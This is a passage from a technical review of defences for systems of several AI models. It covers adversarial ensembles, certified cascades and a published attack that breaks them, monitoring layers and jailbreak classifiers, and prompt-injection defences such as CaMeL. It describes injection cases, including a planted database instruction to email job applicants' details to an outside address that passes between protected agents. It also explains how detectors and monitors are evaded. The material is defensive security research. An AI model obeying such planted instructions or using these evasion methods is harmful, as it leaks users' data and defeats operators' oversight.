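If transfer comes from models learning the same task in the same way, giving them different tasks should reduce it. Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, used logical rules to connect a road-sign classifier to auxiliary models that recognise a sign's colour, shape and content. Under a permissive rule, a feature is enough to identify the sign, so a sign with the word "STOP" is a stop sign. Under a preventative rule, a feature is necessary, so a stop sign must be octagonal.

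The main classifier and each rule have a weight. For each possible answer, the pipeline adds up the weights of the rules that the answer satisfies, plus the main classifier's weight if the answer matches the classifier's output. The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its total. Suppose an attack makes the main classifier label a speed-limit sign as a stop sign, while the shape model finds no octagon. If the main classifier has weight 1 and the rule that stop signs are octagonal has weight 2, "stop sign" totals 1 and "not a stop sign" totals 2. The probability of a stop sign is e¹/(e¹ + e²), or 27%, so the pipeline overrules the classifier. If the shape model had found an octagon, both answers would have satisfied the rule, so it would not have affected the result. Preventative rules like this one can only count against an answer, while permissive rules can only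 count in favour of one.

The pipeline learns the weights from examples. In theory, an auxiliary model that stays reliable under attack gets a larger weight, even if it is not very accurate. Gürel and colleagues also proved that the pipeline's accuracy rises quickly with the number of auxiliary models. In a simplified case with n models for each type of rule, accuracy is at least 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²), where each model gives its evidence correctly at rate α and wrongly at rate ε. With α = 0.75, ε = 0.25 and n = 10, the bound is 99.3%, even if the attacker always fools the main classifier. But the proof assumes that the models' errors are independent given the true answer and whether the input is an attack, and the transfer of attacks between models undermines that assumption.

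The experiment used 12 types of German road sign, as Yang and colleagues' did. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary main classifier and an adversarially trained one, each with and without the auxiliary models. The attacker could change every pixel by up to the stated amount on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Largest change to a pixel | Ordinary classifier | With auxiliary models | Adversarially trained classifier | With auxiliary models |
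|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% | 98.3% | 93.7% | 96.8% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 85.4% | 84.2% | 92.1% |
| 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% | 71.8% | 81.6% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 48.9% | 43.2% | 59.2% |
| 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% | 13.0% | 30.6% |

The auxiliary models also recovered some of the accuracy on clean images that was lost through adversarial training. Against an attack designed for physical stop signs, they raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 5% to 87.5%, though the percentages in that test are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests it used only about 40 images. They also improved accuracy on images with artificial fog, snow and other distortions that adversarial training had not prepared the classifier for.

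In these tests, however, the attacker had full access only to the main classifier and did not try to fool the auxiliary models. The table measures how well the auxiliary models correct the main classifier when it is attacked, and is much weaker evidence of how well the system would withstand an attack on all of them. Gürel and colleagues partly addressed this with black-box attacks, in which the attacker trained a substitute on either the main classifier or the whole pipeline. The pipeline still did better than the main classifier alone. A full-access attack on every model at once would be a harder test. The certificates of Yang and colleagues cover that case, but only for small changes.

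### An ensemble for network intrusion detection

Security researchers still propose ensembles without testing them against an adaptive attacker. *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence with two layers. In the first, seven classifiers examine a record of network traffic and an eighth model combines their answers. If the result is "malicious", the system stops. If it is "harmless", the record goes to an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal traffic. A large reconstruction error suggests that the traffic is abnormal, so the system relabels it as malicious. The first layer's training data also included adversarial examples.

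The adversarial examples came from two sources. One was a generator network trained to fool a discriminator and three simple classifiers. The other was the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step in the direction that most increases a model's error, here calculated on a separate neural network. Neither attack was designed around the finished two-layer defence, so the defence was not tested against an adaptive attacker. He et al. had already warned in 2017 that the fast gradient sign method can fail where a repeated search succeeds.

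On the older of two traffic datasets, the defence had the best F1 score against the generator's attacks, at 77.2% against 76.3% for a plain nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a record according to the most similar known records. On the newer dataset, the nearest-neighbour classifier scored higher than the defence both on the attacks (82.0% to 79.8%) and on unmodified traffic (81.5% to 73.6%). The nearest-neighbour classifier had no adversarial training, so the comparison favoured the ensemble.

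Testing the parts separately showed that most of the improvement came from hardening the classifiers with adversarial training, which is the first view's remedy, and little from having a second model, the autoencoder, check their answers. On the older dataset, the first layer alone detected 72.4% of attacks. Adding the autoencoder raised this to 77.8%, adding adversarial training instead raised it to 90.3%, and adding both raised it to 93.0%. On the newer dataset, the autoencoder added only 0.2 percentage points.

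### Certified cascades

Tests like these can miss an attack that someone later finds, so researchers have also tried to prove that an ensemble is robust. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examines a popular attempt, the certified cascade. (Some papers also use "cascade" for attacks that spread between agents, which is a separate topic.) Each model in the cascade comes with a certifier, which tries to prove that no change to the input of size up to ε would alter that model's answer. The cascade tries the models in a fixed order, returns the first certified answer, and labels its own output as certified. If no model's answer is certified, it returns the last model's answer without a certificate.

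The design is attractive because it uses only the models' answers and certificates, so an engineer can combine models of different types and replace any of them freely. It also seems to combine the models' strengths, since an input needs a certificate from only one of them. However, the cascade's certificate can be false even when every individual certificate is true.

Suppose, for example, that an input is a single number that an attacker can change by up to 1. Model A labels numbers above 0 as malicious, and model B labels numbers above 2 as malicious. Each model is certified for inputs more than 1 away from its own boundary. The cascade runs A first.

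| Input | Model A | Model B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Malicious, certified | Harmless, not certified | Malicious, certified |
| 0.8 | Malicious, not certified | Harmless, certified | Harmless, certified |

When the input is 1.2, A is 1.2 away from its boundary, so its answer is certified and the cascade returns "malicious". The attacker then lowers the input by 0.4, well within the permitted change. At 0.8, A still answers "malicious", as its certificate guaranteed, but it is now too close to its boundary to be certified. The cascade therefore uses B, which is 1.2 away from its own boundary, and returns B's certified answer, "harmless". Both certificates hold, but each covers only one model's answer, and nothing guarantees that the cascade will keep relying on the same model.

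Mangal and colleagues developed an attack that exploits this flaw. For a given input, the attack looks for a model in the cascade whose answer differs from the cascade's. It then searches for a small change to the input that removes the certificates of all earlier models while leaving the chosen model certified. It can also target the last model, whose answer the cascade can use without a certificate.

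They tested the attack on cascades that other researchers had trained and published. In one cascade for handwritten digits, the designers' method counted 96.3% of test images as certified and correctly classified. The attack found a change that fooled the cascade for 88.7% of those images, and the cascade's accuracy under attack was 11.2%. The best single model in the cascade had a valid certificate for 95.5% of images. Adding more certified models had therefore made the guarantee false and the system far easier to fool.

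The damage was smaller on colour photographs, where the attack succeeded on 3% to 18% of the certified images. Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack was almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its best single model, but their results show this in only 7 of 15 cases, all seven with handwritten digits. In the other eight, the cascade's accuracy was still higher under this attack, although the certificate is invalid in every case and a stronger attack might find more failures.

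### Voting that keeps the guarantee

Weighted voting avoids the flaw. Each model has a fixed share of the vote, and the answer with the largest share wins. The ensemble is certified only if the certified votes for the winner exceed the certified votes for any rival plus all the uncertified votes. Certified models cannot change their answers within the permitted distance, so the worst case is that every uncertified model switches to the strongest rival, and the certification condition already allows for that.

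If A and B had equal votes in the example above, the ensemble would have no certificate at 0.8, because B's certified half of the vote does not exceed A's uncertified half. If a third model were also certified as harmless there, two thirds of the vote would outweigh one third and the certificate would be valid. Like a cascade, the method needs only the models' answers and certificates, so the models can still be replaced. But it has to run every model, whereas a cascade can stop at the first certified answer.

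The larger drawback is that the models' certified inputs must overlap. In Mangal and colleagues' ideal case, three models are each certified and correct on 50 of 100 inputs, and two of the three cover each of 75 inputs. The vote is then certified and correct on those 75 inputs, 25 more than any single model. The vote would gain nothing if all three models covered the same 50 inputs, and an equally weighted vote would certify nothing if no input had more than one certified model.

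Real models fell far short of the ideal. In the published cascades, each later model had trained on the inputs that earlier ones could not certify, so the models' coverage barely overlapped. Equal voting cut certified accuracy on the handwritten digits from 95.5% to 0.01%. When Mangal and colleagues let an algorithm choose the weights, it usually gave more than 99% of the vote to one model, and the ensemble matched that model. They then trained new models independently on the full data, but these were too similar to add much. In 23 configurations, neither equal nor learned weights beat the best single model's certified accuracy.

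Engineers can also average the models' internal scores and certify the result as one large model, so that separately certified votes don't need to overlap. But the certifier then needs either the internal details of every model or many extra runs of each, and replacing a model invalidates the certificate, as it does for a chain certified as a whole.

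## The case for one defence layer around all the models

The third view is that engineers should leave the models as they are and monitor the traffic around them. A shared defence layer works even for models the operator cannot retrain, such as those rented from another company. It can also cover the ordinary program code between models, where Evtimov and colleagues found many of the vulnerabilities in deployed systems.

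Avendano (2022) makes the case in *Safeguarding AI with AI Detection and Response*, a post written for HiddenLayer, which sells such software. Avendano argues that hardening makes a model slower, less effective and more expensive to retrain, and that most attacks begin with unusual queries, so an operator who monitors queries can detect an attack early and stop it. The post gives no detection or false-alarm rates. It describes four attacks made with public tools. One, on a malware detector, set off many alerts; for the other three, the post explains only how monitoring could detect them.

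### Gateways, sidecars and taps

Suppose a company uses three models in series to pay invoices. The first reads the amount from a scanned invoice, the second writes a summary, and the third decides whether to pay. The invoice is for 1,200, but the summary gives the amount as 12,000, and the third model approves the payment.

A gateway is a checkpoint at the system's edge that every request and answer passes through. It is easy to install and applies one policy to all traffic. In this example it would record the scan and the approved payment, but it could detect the error only by rereading the invoice. It also has no access to material that components fetch from inside the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates this limit with assumed detection rates. An input filter cuts the success rate of direct prompt injections from 40% to 12%, but that of injections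 hidden in retrieved documents only from 80% to 76%.

Some gateways sit further inside the system. LiteLLM, a program that relays calls to language models, can run checks before, during and after each call, according to its *HiddenLayer Guardrails* documentation. *Multimodal Guardrails*, a design pattern from the Australian research agency CSIRO, puts the checks between a language model and all other components, so they cover messages from the system's memory as well as from users.

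A sidecar is a small monitor that runs beside one model and reads its input and output. The summarizer's sidecar could catch the change from 1,200 to 12,000 if the summarizer made it. If faulty code between the second and third models made the change, each model's output would still be consistent with its own input, so no sidecar working alone would detect it.

A tap copies the messages on a link between components and sends them to a central collector. With taps on every link, the collector can compare both amounts, whichever component made the change. Taps give no access to a model's internal workings, and they miss traffic that bypasses the links, such as an agent opening a web page directly. A tap that only copies messages also cannot stop them, so the next component already has the message by the time the collector raises an alarm.

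HiddenLayer's product combines these designs, with a client beside each model reporting to one remote service. The company has patented several versions. Patent Leaderboard's *Chris Sestito*, a list of one inventor's patents, includes US patent 12,026,255 on monitoring models for adversarial attacks, granted in July 2024. Prosecution Insights' *Detecting and Responding to Malicious Acts Directed Towards Machine Learning Model* reproduces a patent examiner's assessment of a pending HiddenLayer application, which describes the mechanism in more detail. A proxy, a program that relays traffic, pairs each input with the model's output and sends the pair to a remote engine, where a second model calculates an attack score. If the score passes a threshold, the proxy replaces the first model's output with a different response.

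The examiner accepted in 2026 that the application describes these components and data flows, but objected that it does not explain how the second model turns inputs and outputs into a score. Avendano writes that HiddenLayer keeps its detection methods secret so that attackers cannot work around them. Outsiders can therefore assess the architecture but have little basis for assessing the detector.

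US patent 12,293,277, listed on Patent Leaderboard's *Kenneth Yeung* page with a date of May 2025, concerns "sequential sidecars" for multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. In its patent *Generative AI model protection using sidecars* (2025), HiddenLayer uses "sidecar" in a narrower sense, to mean a second generative model that receives the same prompt as the main one. Adapting a language model to a company's needs can weaken its trained refusals, so the sidecar may be the unadapted original. If the sidecar refuses the prompt, the proxy can withhold it from the main model. In the patent's design, several sidecar models can also run in sequence, and a lightweight monitor near the model can screen traffic and send only doubtful cases to larger models elsewhere.

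### Following one request

In a series arrangement, the layer must match each message to its request. The gateway gives each request an identifier, and every component copies it onto its output. If the invoice is request 7421, the collector can retrieve all messages marked 7421 and check that the amount is the same in each. These messages, in order, form the request's trace. The gateway should assign the identifier itself, because an attacker who could choose one might mix a malicious request into someone else's trace.

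Comparing intermediate outputs reveals only inconsistencies. If an attacker alters the scan so that the first model reads 12,000, every later message will match that figure.

In a parallel arrangement, the layer can compare the models' answers and raise an alarm when they differ too much. Suppose three fraud models normally give similar scores, but one payment scores 0.92, 0.88 and 0.07. The vote might still block the payment, while the alarm alerts the operator that someone may have found a way to fool the third model. The layer needs taps before the vote to do this, since a gateway receives only the combined answer. Yeon, Ha and colleagues apply the idea inside one multimodal model in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*. They compare the model's prediction from the text alone with its prediction from the image alone. These predictions are usually compatible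 for harmless inputs, but less so for attacks that split malicious intent between text and image.

A disagreement alarm misses attacks that fool all the models in the same way. Such attacks are likely because inputs designed to fool one model often transfer to others. He and colleagues defeated feature squeezing, an alarm of this kind, on every image they tried. Harmless but ambiguous inputs also cause disagreement, so the operator must set the alarm's threshold using ordinary traffic.

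In concurrent use, the models handle separate requests, so there may be no related outputs to compare. The layer can instead keep a history for each requester across all the models. If an attacker sends 90 queries to each of ten models, a monitor with a threshold of 100 queries per model raises no alarm, but a shared history records all 900. The content of the queries matters too. Avendano suggests measuring the distance between successive inputs from one requester, since an attacker searching for a model's decision boundary often sends long runs of nearly identical inputs. The patent *Detection of privacy attacks on machine learning models* describes a monitor that examines how a model's internal activity is distributed over many queries, because a single query may look harmless.

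These histories depend on identifying the requester. An attacker can spread queries over many accounts, and linking those accounts to the same attacker is a separate problem. An office with a shared network address can also look like one very active user.

Batching makes every kind of record less precise. To save computing time, a server may process 32 requests together. If the monitor records only that the batch took four seconds instead of one, it cannot identify which request caused the delay, and blocking the whole batch would stop up to 31 harmless requests. If one stage drops or reorders items, the tenth output may no longer belong to the tenth input, so each item needs its own identifier throughout. When a component merges information from several requests into one output, such as a daily report, the record has to list every request that contributed.

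### What the layer can do about an attack

A monitor that detects a possible attack can block the message, slow the requester down, alter the message, substitute another model's answer, or alert a person. Each response also affects the components that would have used the original output.

Blocking a suspicious message protects the next component but leaves it without input. That component may wait until it times out, or treat the missing text as an empty document and carry on. In an ensemble, losing one of three votes can change the result. The layer should therefore send an explicit notice that it blocked the message. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a test in which four memory defences for language-model agents, wrapped around one another, accidentally cut off the component that ranks search results from the stored data, so it failed on every question. The fault caused a crash, so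 the researchers found and fixed it before the reported runs, but the paper warns that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

Slowing a requester works best against attacks that need many queries. At ten queries an hour, an attack that needs 900 takes almost four days. But if the layer holds messages in a queue that other users share, it delays those users too, and later components sit idle.

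A defence layer can alter a message by removing part of it. In LiteLLM's gateway, if HiddenLayer's service returns "Redact", the proxy rewrites the text before passing it on. This protects a customer's account number, but a later component that needs the number to find the customer's record will fail. Avendano also suggests altering the scores that a model returns, so that an attacker cannot use them to locate the model's decision boundary. Within the system, however, altered scores would cause errors in any later model trained on accurate ones. The safer design sends accurate scores to other components and alters only those that leave the system.

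Substituting another model keeps the system running, but the substitute makes different errors. Wu and colleagues found that even a more accurate distance model could worsen the performance of the car and pedestrian detectors after it. The operator should therefore test the whole system with the substitute before an attack makes the switch necessary.

An alert leaves the message unchanged, so the next component receives its usual input, but it may send the payment before anyone reads the alert. Alerts suit uncertain cases, where a wrong block would do more harm than a short delay in reacting. Avendano also proposes redirecting an attacker's traffic so that analysts can study it.

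### Classifiers around a language model

The best-documented layers in commercial use surround a language model and mainly guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model give help its developer trained it to refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a system with one classifier for prompts and another for replies. On 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai service, the system increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and it added 23.7% to the computation required. Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, reports that 4.4% of attacks against the system succeed.

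The next version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges a reply together with the prompt because some harmful replies look harmless alone. It checks the reply in small pieces as the model writes it. The change improved protection but used 50% more compute than the older system.

They then reduced the compute needed by checking in two stages. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a very small model that reads the protected model's internal activity. The protected model has already computed this activity, so the probe adds almost no compute. When the probe's score passes a threshold, an external classifier examines the exchange, and the system bases its decision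 on a weighted average of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier).

Red-teamers, who were paid to attack the system, tried to get it to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

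| System | High-risk attacks found | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (oldest system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. If the oldest system in the table still added about 23.7% to the compute needed to run the protected model, the final one would add less than 1%. The probe sent 5.5% of real traffic to the external classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all real traffic, or fewer than one in a hundred of the escalated exchanges. The 0.05% includes any genuine attacks, so the false-refusal rate is at most 0.05%.

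The evidence of better protection is weaker, because the final system's rate is based on a single successful attack. At the oldest system's rate, red-teamers would have been expected to find about 3.7 high-risk attacks in 198,000 queries, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none. The tests also differed in the models protected and in some of the questions and rewards.

Combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the classifiers' scores correlated more with each other than with the probe's. This supports the second view's claim that checks work best when they have different weaknesses.

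Google DeepMind uses probes on its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that allows prompts scoring below a lower threshold, flags those scoring above an upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error rate than sending all of them, although the error bars were wide. The paper also reports that a combined system can outperform the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the team changed the probes' design, and the improvements did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attackers.

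The added filter can also cause most of the false refusals. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested an input filter on harmless prompts chosen to resemble dangerous ones. The filter blocked 24 of them, and the language model refused three more.

All of these layers surround one language model, and the laboratories' classifiers each screen for a narrow range of harmful requests. A company with ten different models needs to detect many more kinds of attack and will find it harder to keep false-alarm rates low.

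### Setting thresholds together

If ten monitors each flag 1% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, at least one of them will flag 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, of those requests. That is about 9,600 false alarms a day for a system that handles 100,000 harmless requests. The combined rate could range from 1%, if all ten monitors always flagged the same requests, to 10%, if no two ever did. *ReAP* (2026), which combines two failure monitors, derives an upper limit of 2α when each has a false-alarm rate of α. It therefore measures the combined rate directly instead of relying on the monitors' separate guarantees.

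Monitors that change the traffic can do worse than this arithmetic suggests. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) stacked seven safeguards around a small language model. They tested each safeguard alone and estimated, assuming independence, that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. Overlapping false alarms can't explain the gap, because they would have made the measured rate lower than the estimate. The rate was probably higher because some safeguards alter the prompt or add text to it, which changes what later ones receive. Thresholds can also transfer poorly between kinds of harmless text. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set four of the safeguards to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but this rate did not carry over to other harmless text.

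The simplest remedy is to divide the allowance for false alarms among the monitors. If the whole layer may flag 1% of harmless requests, each of ten monitors gets 0.1%, and the total cannot exceed 1% as long as the monitors do not interfere with one another. The stricter thresholds miss more attacks and take a lot of data to set. A thousand harmless requests would produce, on average, only one false alarm per monitor, far too few to measure a rate of 0.1%. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) had this problem with ten tests for signs that a language model was deteriorating. Each test was allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, but two healthy calibration runs were too few to certify that any test met it. In a simulation with 12 measures and two calibration runs, at least one measure raised a false alarm 98.5% of the time.

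Joint calibration uses the allowance more efficiently. The operator runs all ten monitors on the same large set of harmless requests and converts each score to a rank, so that a score of 0.7 from one monitor can be compared with a score of 40 from another. Each request's combined score is its highest rank from any monitor, and the operator sets the alarm threshold so that only 1% of the harmless requests exceed it. This method automatically accounts for overlap between monitors. If the ten monitors were two groups of five identical ones, each monitor could flag about 0.5% of harmless requests, five times as many as under equal division. The operator then has to check the threshold on fresh requests that the whole system has processed with every monitor active.

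The unit used to calibrate thresholds also matters. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, checks sensor records in short windows and is meant to flag no more than 5% of a healthy machine's windows. It missed this target with thresholds set on individual windows but met it with thresholds set on complete runs, with average rates between 2.1% and 3.4%, as long as the calibration machines resembled those in use. For a pipeline, the corresponding unit is the whole request, or the whole conversation if the layer keeps a history.

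Operators can also require two monitors to agree before blocking a request. With ten independent monitors that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, this reduces false blocks to about 0.43%, but an attack that only one monitor can detect gets through. Alternatively, operators can flag doubtful requests and block only the clearest cases. In Patil's simulation of a government chatbot, this reduced the false-positive rate from 13.8% to 2.9%. The 2.9% excludes harmless requests that were only flagged, which someone may still have to review.

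When an alarm only sends a request to a second monitor that needs more computing time, a false alarm uses up some of that time instead of causing a refusal. *Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) sets the threshold for this step with a statistical guarantee on either the computing time or the error rate. The system can always meet a limit on computing time by not using the second monitor, but the available monitors may not be accurate enough to meet a limit on errors. In that case, the procedure returns no threshold.

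### Delay, privacy and a single point of failure

When checks run one after another, their delays add up. If a pipeline has five links and each check takes 40 milliseconds, the layer adds 200 milliseconds to every request. HiddenLayer's sidecar patent describes a way to reduce this delay: run the sidecar and the main model at the same time, and hold back the answer until both have finished. If the model takes 800 milliseconds and the check takes 100, the check adds no delay. But this is safe only if the model does nothing except write an answer, because an agent that can send emails may send one before the check finishes.

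A layer that records all traffic also gathers every component's secrets in one place. Someone who broke into it could read users' documents and learn which models the system contains. Avendano responds that HiddenLayer receives only the numerical vectors that a model takes as input and cannot reconstruct the original data from them. This protects some data less than others, since a payment's vector may include the amount itself. Analysing traffic on the operator's own machines, which the sidecar patent also allows, protects better against exposure to the vendor. The operator can also delete routine records quickly and keep only those connected with alarms.

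The layer can fail, and the operator must decide in advance what happens then. If the system fails open, requests continue without checks, and an attacker has a reason to overload the layer. If it fails closed, requests stop, and the same overload shuts down every model. Patil's design fails closed, refusing to respond if the safety classifier stops working. An operator could make different choices for different components, for example stopping payments while allowing a model to draft text. The operator could also keep simple local checks running when the central service is unavailable.

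An attacker who found a way past a central detector would also remove its protection from every component at once. Avendano traces HiddenLayer's origin to a similar bypass in 2019, when an attacker found a single method that made almost any malware look harmless to one antivirus company's model. Using different detectors on different links would limit the damage, but they would have to divide the false-alarm allowance between them.

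## The case for restricting what may pass between models

According to the fourth view, some attacks will get past every detector, so the defender should decide in advance what each component may receive, send and do. An attacker who fools one component then gains little control over the others. Ordinary computers have a similar protection. As *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) points out, they can mark an area of memory as data and refuse to run anything in it as code. Language models lack such a barrier, which is why prompt injection works, so the defender puts one between the components instead.

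### Least privilege

The simplest restriction is least privilege, which gives each component only the tools and data its job requires. In the invoice system described earlier, the summarizer doesn't need access to the bank account, so an attacker who fools the summarizer should not be able to use it to make a payment directly. Ordinary software has to enforce the limit, for example with access tokens that a gateway checks, because an attacker may be able to override a limit that exists only in the model's prompt. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* adds that such limits reduce the worst possible damage but don't prevent misuse within them. For example, the fooled summarizer can still report an amount of 1,200 as 12,000.

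Engineers can limit what a component reads in the same way. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes two robots, Alice and Bob, whose actions a language model chose together in a single call. An instruction planted only in Alice's observations spread to Bob at a rate of 60%. When each robot had its own call, containing only its own observations, the rate fell to zero because Bob's call no longer contained the attacker's text. Alice still followed the planted instruction. Five runs of each arrangement are too few for precise rates.

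### Separating instructions from untrusted text

Many agents can't avoid untrusted text, because their job is to read emails or web pages. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting such an agent into two models. A privileged model plans the work and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text but has no tools. When the quarantined model summarises an email, the privileged model receives only a name for the summary, such as "summary 1", which it can use to have the summary shown to the user without reading it.

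The split stops an attacker from adding steps to the plan, but the attacker can still change the data that the planned steps use. If the plan is to find an address in a document and send a report there, whoever wrote the document chooses the recipient. Information-flow control, a technique that dates from the 1970s, deals with this by attaching labels to data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how the labels combine. One label lists who may read a piece of data, and another lists who could have written it. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one file, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read a text that draws on both. The text's list of possible writers includes everyone who could have written either file, since any of them could have influenced it.

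Software can then apply two basic rules before each action. An action with serious consequences requires trusted inputs, and a message can be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read all the information used to produce it.

### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) combines the split with labels in a system called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a short example of a plan for when a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that the meeting is at three.

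The privileged model reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a three-line program in a restricted form of Python. The first line fetches the channel's messages, the second has the quarantined model extract Bob's address from them, and the third sends "Meeting at 3pm" to that address. The privileged model finishes writing the program before any model reads a message from the channel.

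An interpreter, which is ordinary software, not a model, runs the program. It stores the messages and labels them untrusted, because anyone in the channel could have written them. It then passes them to the quarantined model, which must return one email address. If an attacker has posted an instruction to delete the channel, the instruction may fool the quarantined model, but that model has no tools and the program has no line that deletes anything. The model can return only an address, which inherits the untrusted label.

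Before running the third line, the interpreter checks the policy for sending messages, a short piece of code that allows or denies the action based on the labels on the inputs. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter blocks the message even if Bob's address is genuine, since an attacker might have posted a false one. According to TechSpot, CaMeL can instead ask the user to confirm an action like this. If the user had typed Bob's address in the original request, it would count as trusted and the message would go out.

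When the quarantined model may return only one address, its message is typed, or narrow. Narrow messages can also let a planner learn something from untrusted text. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) argues that some tasks are impossible without this. An agent asked to complete the items on a to-do list, for example, has to know what they are. FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, ranks answers by how much information they can carry, from yes or no, through a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy might hide free text from the planner but let it act on a yes or no extracted from an untrusted email, because the sender can influence only that one choice.

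FIDES stopped every prompt injection in its benchmark when its policies were on. It completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent under policy enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1.

### The cost in completed tasks

The benchmark was AgentDojo, which researchers also use to test CaMeL. It has 97 harmless tasks in office work, banking, chat and travel, and can plant injections in what the agent reads. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. The figures below come from later teams that ran the released code. *SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with its own rival system, which completed 59 of the 97 tasks. Nikolaou and colleagues used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, whose plans often failed for reasons unrelated to security. Garby and colleagues ran the 16 banking tasks three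 times on each of two models, with CaMeL's policies on and then off.

| Test of CaMeL | Harmless runs completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all tasks | 49 of 97 | Not tested |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | 36 of 96 | 0 of 588 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | 66 of 96 | 5 of 622 |

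In Garby and colleagues' completed runs, the fixed plan alone stopped all but five of the attacks. Turning the policies on stopped those five as well, but nearly halved the number of harmless runs completed. The fixed plan did so well partly because many of the benchmark's attacks need an action that the plan never contains, as in 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack. An adaptive attacker would concentrate on the data used by planned actions, where only the policies help, so the benchmark probably understates the policies' value.

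Other systems with similar rules have the same problem. Garby and colleagues cite TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 chat tasks without its policies and 8 with them.

A fixed plan is even more restrictive for an agent that works by looking at a screen, clicking and typing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for every situation it can foresee. Its plans had about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the protected agent solved 31 at the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. It also used 1.88 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process.

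### When protected agents call one another

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent, and it can fail when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three CaMeL agents: a manager, a database agent and a messaging agent. They planted an instruction in the database to email job applicants' details to an outside address, then asked the manager to send a summary of those details to a colleague, Julie.

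The database agent and the manager both kept the planted text away from their privileged models, as CaMeL requires. But the manager included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as instructions from its user and added the attacker's email to its plan. Each agent had satisfied its own guarantee, which contradicts the first view's claim that secure components make a secure system.

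Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving agent's privileged model reads, and a set of labelled values, which that model can't read. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the example, the manager would send the instruction "send the attached summary to Julie" and pass the summary separately.

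Multi-CaMeL was tested on a version of AgentDojo that divides each task among several agents, with 949 attacked runs for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The attacks were fairly weak, however. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, and most of the successful attacks were against two older models.

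The additional restriction reduced performance only slightly. On a second benchmark, which used industrial maintenance tasks, separate protection lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, the corresponding drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures occurred because the agent discovered partway through a task that it needed a step the plan did not include. The guarantee applies only to agents arranged in a tree, where each has a single manager. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave shared memory and direct messages between peers to future work.

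### Four defences on a six-agent system

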